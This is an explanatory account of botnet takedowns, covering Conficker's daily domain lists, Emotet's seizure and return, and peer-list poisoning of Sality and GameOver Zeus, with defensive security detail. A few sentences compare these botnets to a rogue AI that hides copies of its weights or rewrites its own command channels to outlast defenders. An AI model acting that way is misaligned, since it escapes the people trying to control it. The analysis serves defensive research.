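A bot has to get its commands from somewhere, however much its code varies, so defenders can disable a botnet without recognising every copy of the malware. If all the bots look for commands at one address, defenders only have to block that address. By 2008 operators were giving their bots dozens of addresses to try. Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared that November, computed a new list of domains every day.

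### How Conficker spread

Conficker exploited a flaw in Windows file and printer sharing that let anyone who could reach a machine over the network run code on it without a password. Microsoft released a patch on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned. For most of 20 November 2008, one research institute's sensors logged about 3,000 computers an hour trying to break in, little more than usual. By 9 am the next day, the figure was 115,000 an hour.

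The second version, Conficker B, followed on 29 December. It also guessed passwords from a list of more than 240 common ones and copied itself to USB sticks. People who saved files to a stick before cleaning a computer could reinfect it by plugging the stick back in.

By late January 2009, researchers had counted 4.7 million internet addresses with version A and 6.7 million with version B. These were running totals, which exaggerate a botnet's size, as they did with Torpig. In early February, fewer than 1 million addresses were active with A and fewer than 3 million with B. Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran, in *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, judged that the numbers in the press were probably too high. They also found a bug in the worm's random number generator that limited its scanning to at most a quarter of all internet addresses.

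### How the bots found their orders

A domain name, such as example.com, stands for the numerical address of a server. If bots look for orders at a fixed list of names, defenders can block the names. A domain generation algorithm avoids this by having the bots compute a fresh list each day. As Symantec pointed out, blacklisting a large set of names that keeps changing is impractical. Porras and colleagues reconstructed version A's algorithm from its code:

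1. The worm asks a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo, for the date.
2. It converts the date into a number, the seed, and gives this to a pseudo-random number generator. The generator's output looks random, but the same seed always produces the same output.
3. It uses the output to choose a length of 5 to 11 letters, then each letter, then one of five endings (.com, .net, .org, .info or .biz).
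4. It makes 250 names in this way.
5. It looks up the names in random order. If a server answers to one of them, the worm asks it for a file, checks the file's signature and runs it.

Version A went through its list every three hours and version B every two. B also used three more domain endings and different constants in its algorithm, so its 250 names differed from A's. All machines infected with the same version had the same list on a given day. The operator could run the algorithm in advance, register a single name and reach every infected machine that was online. The defenders could also run it in advance, but they had to block all 250 names.

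Conficker's operator signed each file with a private key, and every bot carried the matching public key, which can check a signature but not make one. This kept others from taking over the bots by registering a domain name, as the Santa Barbara researchers had done with Torpig. Anyone else who registered a name could see which machines called in but could not make them run anything, including a program to remove the worm.

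The author kept this protection up to date. Version B used MD6, a file-fingerprinting method its designers had published only weeks earlier. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) reports that when the designers fixed a bug in their code, the author put the identical fix into version C. The bug would not have let anyone take over the bots.

### The Conficker Working Group

Defenders had already tried registering a botnet's domain names before its operators could. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye did this to Srizbi, a large spam botnet, but could not afford to continue for more than about two weeks, and the operators regained control.

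The effort against Conficker nearly ran into the same problem of cost. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), a chronology by a staff member of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system, describes how a small company called Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day at its own expense. In late January 2009 the company asked ICANN for help with the cost. Neustar, the registry that runs the .biz domain ending, asked ICANN to waive its fees for the Conficker names. ICANN had never received such a request before, and it agreed.

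On 3 February, people from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, several security groups and the registries that ran the five original domain endings met in Atlanta during a conference on the domain system. The registries volunteered to block the names themselves. The Chinese registry, whose .cn ending was on version B's list, agreed soon afterwards. Microsoft announced the coalition on 12 February, along with a $250,000 reward for information leading to the author's arrest. By then the group had secured every name for the next ten days.

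The group pointed the domain names at sinkholes and pooled the data at Georgia Tech, which competing companies accepted as neutral. The group also had to check names that already belonged to someone. Infected machines were due to contact a domain owned by Southwest Airlines on 13 March, and the traffic could have slowed or shut down the airline's website. The airline redirected the name to one of the group's sinkholes.

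### Fifty thousand names a day

Four days after the announcement, researchers identified a modified version B that could receive updates without contacting a domain. Version C began to reach machines around 4 March. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 top-level domains, most of them country domains. Each machine would try 500 of these names, chosen at random, once a day.

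If the defenders missed one of the 50,000 names, each machine had a 1 percent chance (500/50,000) of trying it that day. If they missed one name every day for 30 days, a given machine had about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.99^30) of making contact at least once. But if they missed one name on version A's or B's list, the botnet's operators could reach every machine with that version that was online that day.

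Missing one name therefore did less harm than before, but losing a whole registry would be serious. Version C chose among 116 domain endings, which gave each ending about 431 names a day, and a machine tried about four names under each. If one registry refused to block its names and the operator registered all 431, about 99 percent of the machines would make contact within a day. Version C's machines could also pass signed files to one another, so the operator could have started with 1 percent of them and let the file spread from there.

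The group had less than three weeks to persuade the registries of more than 100 countries to block the names. ICANN did not always have the right contact details. One registry accused it of making threats, and some would not block names without a court order, which was a problem because the list changed daily. A few said that blocking the names would break their countries' rules, but the vast majority cooperated.

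Journalists expected a disaster on 1 April, but nothing happened. The Rendon Group wrote that the defenders had blocked every name, which seems to conflict with its own report that a few registries had objected. The group had not expected an attack on the first day, when everyone was watching.

#### What got through

Conficker's author used version B's shorter domain list to install version C on machines in March. Porras and colleagues thought the first copies had arrived through domain names, although the defenders had reportedly blocked those names. The defenders then failed to register one name on 10 March and another on 17 March, mainly because of human error. The Rendon Group counts two missed names in one place and three in another, possibly because the higher count includes the first release. In all, nearly a million machines moved to version C.

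Those machines no longer needed domain names. Each version C machine used its own internet address to calculate which ports to listen on, so infected machines could find each other by scanning internet addresses and trying the matching ports. A week after 1 April, Conficker's author used this peer-to-peer network to install Waledac, a spam program, and a fake antivirus product that tried to charge its victims. The program that delivered them was set to delete itself on 3 May. SRI International, where Porras and colleagues worked, noted that defenders had no equivalent of domain blocking for the peer-to-peer network. Defenders have since broken up other peer-to-peer botnets by feeding the bots false addresses.

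### What the group achieved

The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the coalition, and all but one considered it at least a qualified success in preventing a major attack. The members were judging their own work, and they also reviewed the report's draft. There may be other reasons why no major attack happened, such as publicity scaring off Conficker's author or the author wanting only a quick profit. The Rendon Group remarked that the author did not seem to have tried very hard, and some members admitted that a determined author would have found a gap in the blocking.

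The group's blocking was more clearly effective against versions A and B. Most of the infected machines never moved to version C and kept looking up names that the registries had blocked, so the author had no easy way to deliver the better version to them. The blocking worked because the old code could not improve itself, whereas an AI system might be able to.

Blocking did not clean the machines or stop the worm from copying itself, which it could do without orders. In May 2009 Symantec estimated that Conficker was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. About a year after the outbreak, roughly 6 million addresses still showed signs of version A or B, and infections persisted for many years. The number of addresses with version C had fallen from over a million in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in December. Members of the group called the cleaning effort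 an "absolute failure" and said it was "barely even touched". The worm made cleaning harder by blocking access to security companies' websites, and version C took only about a second to close any removal tool it recognised. The group had not made cleaning a central aim at the start, and some members doubted it was ever realistic.

#### What the coalition depended on

Many core members knew one another from earlier campaigns against malware, so they could share sensitive data without much formality. That became harder as the group grew, and Piscitello concluded that trust is hard to scale. By late March at least 300 people were on the group's mailing list, and some members worried that the worm's author was among them. The group moved its main decisions to a core of about a dozen people and divided the rest of the work among smaller teams.

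Most members were volunteers who had other jobs and worked on Conficker at night and on weekends. Nobody could order them to double-check a list, and several members thought two or three paid staff might have prevented some of the March errors. Members often complained of exhaustion. One member thought that Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details, had grown so large partly because everyone was working on Conficker.

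The coalition also needed the registries' consent and could not compel them to cooperate. Blocking names took registry staff time even after ICANN waived its fees, and most of the country registries promised to continue only until the end of 2009. Some later stopped blocking version C's names. Conficker's author had also multiplied the defenders' work by 200 by changing the algorithm. Piscitello concluded that blocking names at the registries does not scale.

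### Glassworm's four channels

Later operators found places to leave orders that no registry controls. Glassworm, a botnet that had targeted software developers since at least early 2025, spread through booby-trapped add-ons for code editors and through packages of shared code. Its operators also used login details stolen from earlier victims to insert malicious code into more than 300 projects on GitHub, the code-hosting site. On 26 May 2026 CrowdStrike, working with Google and the Shadowserver Foundation, cut off the botnet's command channels. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) lists four:

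| Channel | What the bots found there |
|---|---|
| Solana, a public blockchain | Addresses of command servers, in the memo fields of transactions |
| BitTorrent's peer-to-peer network | Configuration data, stored under keys written into the malware |
| Google Calendar | Encoded paths to the command servers, in the titles of events |
| Rented servers | The malware itself |

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many independent computers copy and check. Nobody can delete an old entry, and no single company can take the ledger offline. Even if defenders had seized the rented servers and removed the calendar events, the operators could have rented new servers and posted their addresses on Solana, where the bots would have found them. The operators could have used any open channel to send an update that replaced the lost channels, so the defenders had to cut all four at the same time.

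CrowdStrike does not explain how it cut the blockchain channel. Infected machines now contact an address that CrowdStrike runs, which suggests that the defenders redirected the bots and left the blockchain unchanged. CrowdStrike took part in the takedown and sells protection against such attacks. Reports such as SecurityWeek's *GlassWorm Botnet Disrupted* and Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike, Google Take Down Glassworm Botnet* repeat its claims without independently confirming them. CrowdStrike also did not say how many machines were infected, so it is hard to judge how much the operators lost.

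Glassworm was probably easier to cut off than Conficker because Google, which runs the calendar service, was a partner in the operation, and the defenders did not need 110 registries to agree. CrowdStrike presented the operation as proof that defenders can cripple a criminal network without years of court proceedings. But as with Conficker, cutting the channels did not clean the infected machines. CrowdStrike told organisations to search their network logs for connections to its address and to treat any match as an infection. The operators could also still use the passwords and access keys they had already stolen to get into developers' accounts until the owners changed them.

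## Seizing the servers: Emotet's takedown and return in 2021

Blocking Conficker's domain names left its author's own computers untouched. Police can go further and seize the servers a botnet runs on, as they did in January 2021 with Emotet, a Windows botnet that European police called the world's most dangerous malware. Emotet returned within ten months.

### What Emotet sold

Emotet appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing from bank accounts. By about 2017 its operators were mainly selling access to the machines they infected, according to *Keeping Up with the Emotets* (Boyarchuk, Mariani et al., 2023). Other criminals, including the groups behind the TrickBot botnet, which stole bank details, and the Ryuk ransomware, paid to have their own malware installed on those machines. *Good Europol Hunting* (Arete, 2021) reports that Emotet could sit unnoticed on a machine for weeks or months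 before it installed TrickBot, which could then lead to a ransomware attack.

Emotet was cheap to run. Britain's National Crime Agency, quoted in Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021), found that the group had moved $10.5 million through one cryptocurrency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on its infrastructure. The $10.5 million is not profit, since the same money may have moved more than once and the group may have used other platforms.

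Emotet spread by email. A victim received a Word document, or a link to one, disguised as an invoice or a shipping notice. The document prompted the reader to enable macros, small programs embedded in Office files, and a macro then downloaded Emotet from a hacked website. Emotet also stole the victim's contacts, passwords and past messages. Its operators used these to send replies within real conversations, so the next victim received an infected document that appeared to come from someone they knew.

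### Relays and spare networks

Emotet bots reached their operators' main servers through a first layer of command servers, often hacked business machines, which relayed messages to servers further back. In 2019 some infected home and office computers also relayed messages. Emotet opened a port on the owner's router so that other bots could connect to them. Such computers made up as much as 80 percent of the command servers that Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted in the old network.

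Losing one relay did the operators little harm. In the first half of 2022, each copy of Emotet carried 20 to 63 server addresses, with an average of 47. If defenders had blocked nine in ten of these addresses at random, a bot with 47 addresses would still have had a 99 percent chance of finding one that worked (1 − 0.9^47). Emotet also used IP addresses instead of domain names, so defenders could not ask domain registries for help the way they did against Conficker.

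Before the takedown, the operators also divided their bots among three separate networks, which researchers call epochs. Each had its own encryption keys and almost entirely its own servers. Boyarchuk and colleagues noted that the operators could move bots between epochs and keep one running if defenders took down another. To stop Emotet, police therefore had to reach the servers behind the relays in every epoch at about the same time.

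### The operation of January 2021

The German investigation began in August 2018, according to BornCity's *German BKA initiate a takedown of Emotet malware infrastructure* (2021). Bertram, a prosecutor in the Frankfurt office that led the German case, wrote in *Gefangen im Netz* (2022) that investigators first learned of a server in Brazil that was distributing malware for Emotet and whose logs were publicly readable. The logs led to a server in Germany, which police put under surveillance. The surveillance produced no useful leads, but the federal police's analysis of the malware did, and investigators went on to tap many more servers. The FBI's investigation started with a North Carolina school district, where an infection in 2017 disabled the network for about two weeks and cost more than $1.4 million.

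In preparing the takedown, German authorities obtained a court order that also covered servers they had not yet discovered, because Emotet's relays changed constantly. They drafted their requests to the Netherlands, Ukraine and Lithuania with officials there, because police powers differed in each country. Dutch police, for example, could use a new law that let them hack into computers.

On 26 January 2021, police moved against Emotet in several countries at once. Europol and Eurojust, two European Union agencies, coordinated the operation, which involved the Netherlands, Germany, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Lithuania, Canada and Ukraine. German officers seized 17 servers, and two of the three main servers were in the Netherlands. The operation took about 700 command servers offline, according to a National Crime Agency count reported by WeLiveSecurity (2021), a news site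 run by the security company ESET. Access obtained from a suspected operator in Ukraine helped the police take control of the network from the inside.

What happened to the people behind Emotet is less clear. Boyarchuk and colleagues wrote that Ukraine had apprehended two people who deployed and managed Emotet's servers, and Vice reported raids in Kharkiv in which police seized cash and gold bars. But OCCRP's *Europol* (2021) reported only that the Ukrainian police had "identified" two citizens. Eighteen months later, Bertram listed searches of one suspect and two witnesses in Ukraine, followed by interviews, but no arrests. The Ukrainians may have made arrests in a case of their own, but there is little evidence that police detained anyone for long.

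### The update that removed Emotet

The police used Emotet's own update system to disconnect the infected machines:

1. On about 26 January, officers replaced the Emotet file on servers they controlled with one they had written.
2. Infected machines downloaded the new file as a routine update.
3. The new file contacted only police servers, so the operators could no longer send the machine orders or further malware.
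4. On 25 April 2021 the file stopped Emotet and deleted the settings that started it with Windows.

Hasherezade and Segura (2021), who analysed the police file for the security company Malwarebytes, found that new victims who opened an infected document after the takedown could also receive it instead of the criminals' version. The two analysts suggested that the three-month delay before removal gave administrators time to collect evidence and look for other infections. Early reports wrongly gave the removal date as 25 March instead of 25 April because the code numbers the months from zero, so month 3 is April.

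The file did not remove other malware that Emotet had already installed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Company machines that also had TrickBot, for example, remained infected with it. Police forces passed the victims' addresses to national response teams, which asked internet providers to warn their customers.

Nobody has published a firm count of the machines the update cleaned. The U.S. Department of Justice reported about 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and 17 January 2021, but that figure is a running total based on internet addresses, the kind of count that overstated Torpig's size sevenfold. German police reported in April that more than 50,000 systems had been redirected to their servers, according to TechTarget's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. WaterISAC's *Emotet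 Effectively Exhausted* (2021) wrote that the removal command was meant for roughly one million. The German figure may leave out machines that contacted other countries' servers, but it is the only one of the three that counts machines after the takedown. Jérôme Segura told Duo that even a count of machines that received the file would not show how many were cleaned, because the removal routine may not have run on all of them.

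### TrickBot brings Emotet back

In February 2021 Arete predicted at least five to six weeks of disruption to Emotet. TrickBot had recovered in about four weeks from an attempt to disrupt it in October 2020, partly because its bots had a backup channel for finding new servers. Emotet had no such channel, so its operators could not reach the machines they had already infected, and Emotet did not return for almost ten months.

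In mid-November 2021 the security researcher Luca Ebach noticed that TrickBot was installing a new version of Emotet on machines it had already infected. Cryptolaemus, a volunteer group that had helped police map the old network, told The Record that TrickBot had done this before and that the group had known Emotet could return this way (*Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*, 2021). New command servers were running, but the network was small and not yet sending spam. ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead* (2021) reported that the infected emails soon resumed, using the same kind of Office documents as before.

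The new network grew slowly at first. Black Lotus Labs saw few bots before mid-January 2022, and its counts swung widely afterwards:

| Period | Bots | Command servers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2019, old network | 40,000 a day on average | More than 300 in a month |
| Late February to 4 March 2022 | Not given | 77 a day on average |
| Just after 4 March 2022 | 2,855 | 36 |
| About 8 March 2022 | 6,435 | 62 |

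From November to early March the new network had used about 130,000 different bots in 179 countries. Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues (2021), at the security company Check Point, gave a more alarming estimate in December, putting Emotet's activity at half its January 2021 level or more. But they measured activity, and a fairly small number of machines can send a lot of spam. The dip in March did not last. The antivirus company Kaspersky counted 9,086 victims that month, up from 2,843 in February, according to EngineerIT.

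The operators had also replaced the single RSA key that protected the old version's traffic with two elliptic curve keys, one for encryption and another for checking that orders were genuine. If police had found the old private key on a seized server, it would have been useless against the new network. In April 2022 Emotet began moving to 64-bit code. New modules stole card details from the Chrome browser and messages from the Thunderbird mail program. WeLiveSecurity (2023) explained that two others collected information about each infected machine, mainly so that the operators could recognise security researchers posing as victims. By March 2022 the infected home and office computers that used to serve as relays had not reappeared.

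### What the takedown left in place

The takedown did empty the old botnet. Emotet's operators started the new one on machines already infected with TrickBot, which suggests that they had kept none of their own, and for ten months nobody could buy access from them. But other loaders, such as BazarLoader and IcedID, took Emotet's place for a while, so its customers could still get into victims' networks.

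The clearest reason Emotet could return is that its partner, TrickBot, had infected machines. Police had cut Emotet's operators off from all their bots, and TrickBot gave the operators new ones. Researchers watched TrickBot install the new version of Emotet, and Check Point had seen more than 140,000 TrickBot victims since the attempt to disrupt that botnet.

Someone must also have kept the program's source code. The new version shared the old one's design, but its developers had changed its encryption and moved it to 64-bit processors, which would be very hard without the source. Seizing servers doesn't remove a copy kept elsewhere. A rogue AI's equivalent would be a copy of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a machine that nobody had found.

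The code alone does not show who was using it. At least some of the original operators were probably still free, since the group resumed its old partnership with TrickBot and its old style of email. John Fokker, a former Dutch cybercrime investigator, had warned in January 2021 that success often depends on detaining the main people for a longer period, Lyngaas reported for CyberScoop. The FBI was still investigating Emotet's operators, and one of its search warrants produced nothing, according to court records described by KTVZ.

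The evidence that customers pushed for the return is weaker. The threat intelligence company AdvIntel believed that the Conti ransomware group had encouraged Emotet's return because Conti relied on it to get into victims' networks, according to Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken*. That would explain why someone rebuilt the network, and Bitsight's *Emotet Botnet Rises Again* found the new Emotet delivering malware such as Qbot for others. But Conti could have used the loaders that had replaced Emotet, and the deliveries show only that Emotet had customers after its return.

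### How Emotet faded

Emotet declined for a second time after Microsoft began blocking macros by default in Office documents from the internet at the end of July 2022. Microsoft had tried this in April but withdrew the change because of complaints. Emotet infections fell sharply, and WeLiveSecurity reported no significant activity that summer. Some of the drop may have been a coincidence, since Emotet had also gone quiet in the summer of 2019. But its operators then tried other kinds of file and struggled to find one that worked as well.

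Emotet resumed sending spam on 7 March 2023 after a pause of several months, according to Cisco Talos (2023), the research arm of the network company Cisco. The first emails carried Word documents with macros, which Office now blocked. Later that month, the emails switched to files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, with a fake "View" button that ran a hidden script. Another campaign imitated the US tax office. The campaigns shrank, and both epochs were inactive by the beginning of April.

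WeLiveSecurity thought the most likely reason was that the operators had failed to find a good replacement for macros. It also mentioned a rumour that someone had bought one or both epochs in January 2023. It couldn't confirm this, but one epoch had begun to behave oddly. Its new version logged its own steps to a file, as if for someone who did not fully understand the program, and it sent out its spam module widely, although the operators had previously sent the module only to machines they considered safe.

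Emotet was still silent in July 2023, but it may have become active again since. In May 2024 police in several countries acted against TrickBot, IcedID and four other malware families in Operation Endgame. heise online's *Operation Endgame* does not list Emotet among the six. It may no longer have been active, or police may have chosen other targets.

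## Breaking up peer-to-peer botnets

Police could seize Emotet's servers, and the Conficker Working Group could block domain names, but a peer-to-peer botnet may have neither. Defenders have still broken up several of these networks by posing as infected machines and feeding false addresses to the real ones. On 31 August 2026 they did this to Sality, whose peer-to-peer network had been running since 2008.

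### How orders travel without a server

Each bot in a peer-to-peer botnet stores a peer list of other infected machines' addresses. It regularly contacts machines on the list to check that they are online, collect more addresses and request new orders. This way of spreading information is called gossip. The operator sends an order to a few bots, and the rest receive it from their neighbours.

Orders spread more slowly by gossip between bots than from a central server. In Sality, a round of contacts took 40 minutes. If the number of bots with a new order doubled each round, an order given to one bot would reach 15,000 bots after 14 rounds, or a little over nine hours. But the network keeps working when it loses machines. TechCentral.ie's *International effort shuts down long-running Sality botnet* quotes Europol's explanation that disrupting parts of such a network does not necessarily bring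 down the rest.

Most infected machines can connect to the internet but cannot accept incoming connections, because they sit behind a firewall or share a public address with other computers. The botnet therefore depends on the minority that anyone can reach, which CrowdStrike calls super peers. They answer the other bots' requests, and in most peer-to-peer botnets they are the only machines on the peer lists.

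A peer-to-peer botnet accepts connections from unknown machines, so its operator needs a way to keep outsiders from issuing commands. Most operators signed their commands with a private key, as Conficker's author did, but the operator of Storm, a spam botnet that appeared in January 2007, did not. Storm's first version ran on Overnet, an existing file-sharing network, where its bots mixed with ordinary users. The bots computed lookup keys from the time and used them to find their commands. Researchers could compute the same keys and place their own machines where the bots would look, which kept the bots from finding their real servers. In 2008 another group showed that anyone could make Storm's bots run any program.

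### Pure and mixed designs

Some operators kept servers behind their peer-to-peer networks, often to collect what the bots stole. Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013), in *SoK*, compared the designs of the botnets that had appeared since 2006, including these five:

| Botnet | First seen | Servers behind the peers | Signed orders | Backup channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | January 2007 | Yes | No | None |
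| Sality, peer-to-peer version | Early 2008 | No | Yes | None |
| ZeroAccess | Mid-2009 | No | Yes | None |
| Kelihos | Late 2010 | Yes | Yes | Domain names that led to other infected machines |
| GameOver Zeus | September 2011 | Yes | Yes | 1,000 generated domain names a week |

Kelihos, which mainly sent spam, had three layers. The operators' servers sent commands to reachable bots, which relayed them to the bots that carried them out (Stone-Gross, 2012, *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection*).

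GameOver Zeus stole bank logins. Earlier versions of Zeus had relied on central servers, which defenders learned to track and block routinely. In *Highly resilient peer-to-peer botnets are here*, Andriesse, Rossow and colleagues thought that its developers had moved to a peer-to-peer design to escape this. Infected machines still sent stolen data to servers, but relayed it through a frequently changing set of other bots.

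Shutting down the servers of a mixed botnet usually achieves little by itself, because the operator can use the peer network to direct the bots to new servers. Even Sality, which is labelled a "pure" peer-to-peer botnet, relied on web servers. Its bots exchanged orders without a server, but the orders were mostly lists of web addresses from which to download payloads. Some of the servers hosting these payloads belonged to the operator, and others had been hacked. The last lists before the takedown contained nine addresses.

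### Testing attacks on live botnets

Rossow and colleagues modelled peer-to-peer botnets as directed graphs, G = (V, E), so that they could analyse them regardless of protocol. V is the set of machines, and E contains an arrow from machine u to machine v whenever v is on u's peer list. They divided V into machines that others can contact, machines that can only make outgoing connections, and machines that are offline but still on another machine's list. The more arrows point to a machine, the more it influences how orders spread.

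An attack on the network then consists of adding and deleting arrows. A sinkholing attack succeeds when every live bot has an arrow to at least one sinkhole and no arrow to any other machine that can answer it.

The model also led to two weaknesses that all these botnets share. Bots have to communicate with other machines to receive orders. They also have no secure way to check who those machines are, since this would require a trusted central authority, which would conflict with the design of a self-organising network.

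#### Mapping the network

In November 2012 the researchers counted the machines in eleven active botnets over 24 hours. They crawled every network by requesting addresses from bots' peer lists, and in seven networks they also ran a sensor, a machine that posed as a bot and waited for others to contact it. They had introduced the sensors three weeks earlier so that enough bots would have them on their peer lists.

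In the larger of Sality's two networks, the crawler found 22,351 addresses, of which 8,244 replied, while the sensor received contacts from 912,090. In ZeroAccess, whose bots also listed machines behind firewalls, the sensor found only 1.2 to 1.9 times as many addresses as the crawler. Address changes cannot explain a fortyfold gap between two counts made on the same day, although they can push address counts well above the number of machines, as Torpig showed.

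Fewer than one in a hundred of the Sality addresses that contacted the sensor belonged to machines that the crawler could reach. The crawler probably missed some super peers, because Sality's bots gave out only one randomly chosen address per request. Still, hundreds of thousands of machines appeared to depend on a backbone of perhaps ten thousand super peers, which was good news for anyone planning a takedown.

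#### Splitting it and sinkholing it

Partitioning means deleting the links between groups of bots so that orders cannot pass between them. The researchers tested this only on single machines, because the effects on a whole botnet would be nearly impossible to reverse. They isolated a bot in every network. A bot behind a firewall stayed isolated unless it had a backup channel, since no other bot could contact it to restore its peer list. A super peer recovered quickly because other bots still had its address and contacted it again. Defenders therefore need to reach nearly all the super peers at about the same time.

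Rossow and colleagues generally preferred sinkholing because defenders can adjust the attack later and see which machines are infected. However, an operator can easily spot the sinkholes, since far more bots know about them than about an ordinary machine, and may attack them. The researchers divided sinkholing into three steps: adding the sinkholes to the bots' peer lists, removing the real peers, and ensuring the bots cannot fall back on another channel. They built prototypes and tested them against botnets active at the time.

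Kelihos was easy to attack because its bots preferred recently active peers and a single message could replace a bot's whole peer list. Once an attacker had inserted false entries, bots passed them on to one another.

ZeroAccess was nearly as vulnerable. Each bot kept the 256 most recent peer entries it had received, so false entries with very recent timestamps pushed out the real ones. The newer version also accepted peer lists it had not requested. But real bots constantly announced themselves, and their announcements could overwrite a sinkhole's entry within seconds, so defenders would have had to keep sending false entries.

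GameOver Zeus was harder to break up because one message could change at most ten entries in a bot's peer list, and bots blocked any address that contacted them too often. Bots that had received no update for seven days tried a set of addresses built into the program, then domain names generated by an algorithm. Sinkholing would work only temporarily unless defenders also blocked those channels.

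Sality's peer lists were the most resistant to attack. Each bot kept a reputation score for every peer, which rose when the peer answered correctly and fell when it did not. New peers could replace only those with low scores. The researchers' sinkholes earned high scores by following the protocol exactly, and their addresses spread to many machines behind firewalls. But the real peers also had high scores and stayed on the lists. The researchers found only one way to remove a real peer: they sent a bot a message with that peer's address forged as the sender, which made the bot store the wrong port for it. This worked only on super peers, because firewalls blocked such messages to the other bots.

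These results don't closely match how long the botnets lasted. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived peer-to-peer botnets even though it was fairly easy to sinkhole. A botnet may last a long time only because nobody has yet made the effort to attack it. Attacking a peer-to-peer botnet takes a lot of work because defenders must first work out its protocol.

### How many false entries it takes

Replacing real entries in peer lists with false ones or with sinkholes is called peer-list poisoning. A simple calculation shows why defenders have to be thorough. Suppose every bot's list has 10 entries, and each entry is false with probability s, independently of the others. A bot is cut off only if all 10 are false, which happens with probability s^10:

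| Share of false entries (s) | Bots cut off (s^10) |
|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

When nine in ten entries are false, about two thirds of the bots still have a real peer on their lists. They can get more real addresses from that peer, so the network may repair itself if the defenders stop there. Longer lists make it even harder to isolate the bots. With 250 entries, the length of a Kelihos list, poisoning 99 percent of them at random would cut off only 8 percent of the bots.

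Kelihos was nevertheless easy to sinkhole, because one message replaced every entry in the peer list. A long list protects a botnet only if defenders have to remove the entries one by one.

A sinkhole may also be able to wipe out all the other entries on a bot's list once the bot contacts it. If each bot contacts every peer on its list in each round, a bot escapes only if its list contains no sinkholes, which happens with probability (1 − s)^10. Sinkholes would then have to make up only about 21 percent of the entries, instead of 99 percent, to cut off 90 percent of the bots. Defenders dealt with most of Sality's machines in roughly this way.

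### The operation against Sality

The attack used the routine by which each bot looked after its own list. As CrowdStrike describes it, the operation went as follows:

1. Every 40 minutes, a Sality bot checked whether the peers on its list were online. Peers that replied gained reputation. Those that did not reply lost it, and the bot eventually deleted them.
2. The defenders began with the super peers. They interfered with this check so that the entries for real super peers became invalid, which emptied the lists.
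3. They put the addresses of their own sinkholes into the emptied lists.
4. When a machine behind a firewall contacted a sinkhole during its own routine check, the defenders removed the real peers from its list.
5. Meanwhile, police and their partners took down the web addresses where the payloads were stored. A bot that had already received the latest list of addresses could otherwise have kept downloading from them.

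Starting with the super peers shortened the work and also limited the spread of new orders. Once a super peer had lost contact with the operator's network, it had no new orders to pass on, even to bots that still had its address.

The fourth step solved a problem from 2012, when Rossow and colleagues could not remove high-scoring peers from the lists of machines behind firewalls. CrowdStrike has not published the exact messages it used, but the earlier study contains a likely clue. When a machine behind a firewall contacts an outside computer, the firewall usually lets replies back in for a while, and the researchers had used this opening to check that ZeroAccess bots were genuine. A sinkhole could use the same opening to change the machine's peer list. According to The Record, Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who worked on both projects, told Reuters that the Sality operation was the company's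 most complex botnet takeover yet.

As with Conficker, the bots ran only files signed with the operator's key, so the defenders could isolate the machines but could not make them remove the malware.

### Why the operator could not repair Sality

Sality's protocol had flaws that its operator could not easily fix. Emotet's operators could send every bot a new version of the program, but Sality was a virus that infected other programs' files. CrowdStrike argues that a new version would have had to compete with the old one for the same files. Releasing it would have split the botnet in two.

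Sality's history supports this. It consisted of two separate networks, versions 3 and 4, which used the same basic code but different keys. According to Rossow and colleagues, version 4 fixed a serious flaw in how version 3 downloaded files, but it never replaced the older version. In November 2012 their sensor recorded 95,809 addresses with version 4 and 912,090 with version 3. Both networks were still running in August 2026. Because version 4 kept the same peer-to-peer protocol, both versions had the same weaknesses in how bots managed their peer lists.

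CrowdStrike also blames the lack of any check on who could join Sality, but none of the botnets in the 2013 comparison could authenticate its peers. Sality's operator could have made poisoning harder with a different protocol, such as one that limited how far one peer could alter the entry for another, but would have had to install it on the infected machines.

Sality's operator could have done this without changing the virus, by using it to install another program with a separate, better command channel. Installing other programs was Sality's whole purpose. Rossow and colleagues warned that a botnet of this kind might recover through malware it had already delivered, and that defenders should check the payloads before sinkholing it. CrowdStrike does not say whether it found such a program. If the operator never added one in 18 years, the obstacle was partly a lack of effort or foresight.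 An AI system that could notice the weakness and write the missing program would not have been limited to the 2008 protocol.

### Operation Tovar and GameOver Zeus

Sality had no backup channel and no central command servers. GameOver Zeus had both, and it had survived several attempts to sinkhole it. The criminals behind it made large transfers from victims' bank accounts, with losses ranging from $10,000 to $6.9 million, according to *Gameover Zeus*, a set of slides by three of the investigators (Sandee, Werner and Peterson, 2015). GameOver Zeus also installed the ransomware Cryptolocker.

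On 30 May 2014 the US Justice Department, with police forces and companies from several countries, began Operation Tovar. A court had issued a temporary restraining order that authorised the work. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) describes three parts:

- **The backup domains.** Analysts had worked out how the bots generated their 1,000 domain names a week. They drew up one list for Russia's .ru ending and another for the remaining five endings, and the defenders pointed the names at sinkholes.
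- **The peer lists.** The defenders sent out a list that kept the operators from introducing new peers. It spread from bot to bot and left the infected machines in contact only with a sinkhole.
- **The operators' servers.** Taking these offline kept the operators from reacting during the first hours, while the false list was still spreading.

The domain names were a much smaller problem than with Conficker's version C, which generated 350 times as many, but the defenders still could not ignore them. Bots cut off from their peers would have turned to the domains after a week, and the operators would have needed only one working name to send them signed updates and a new peer list.

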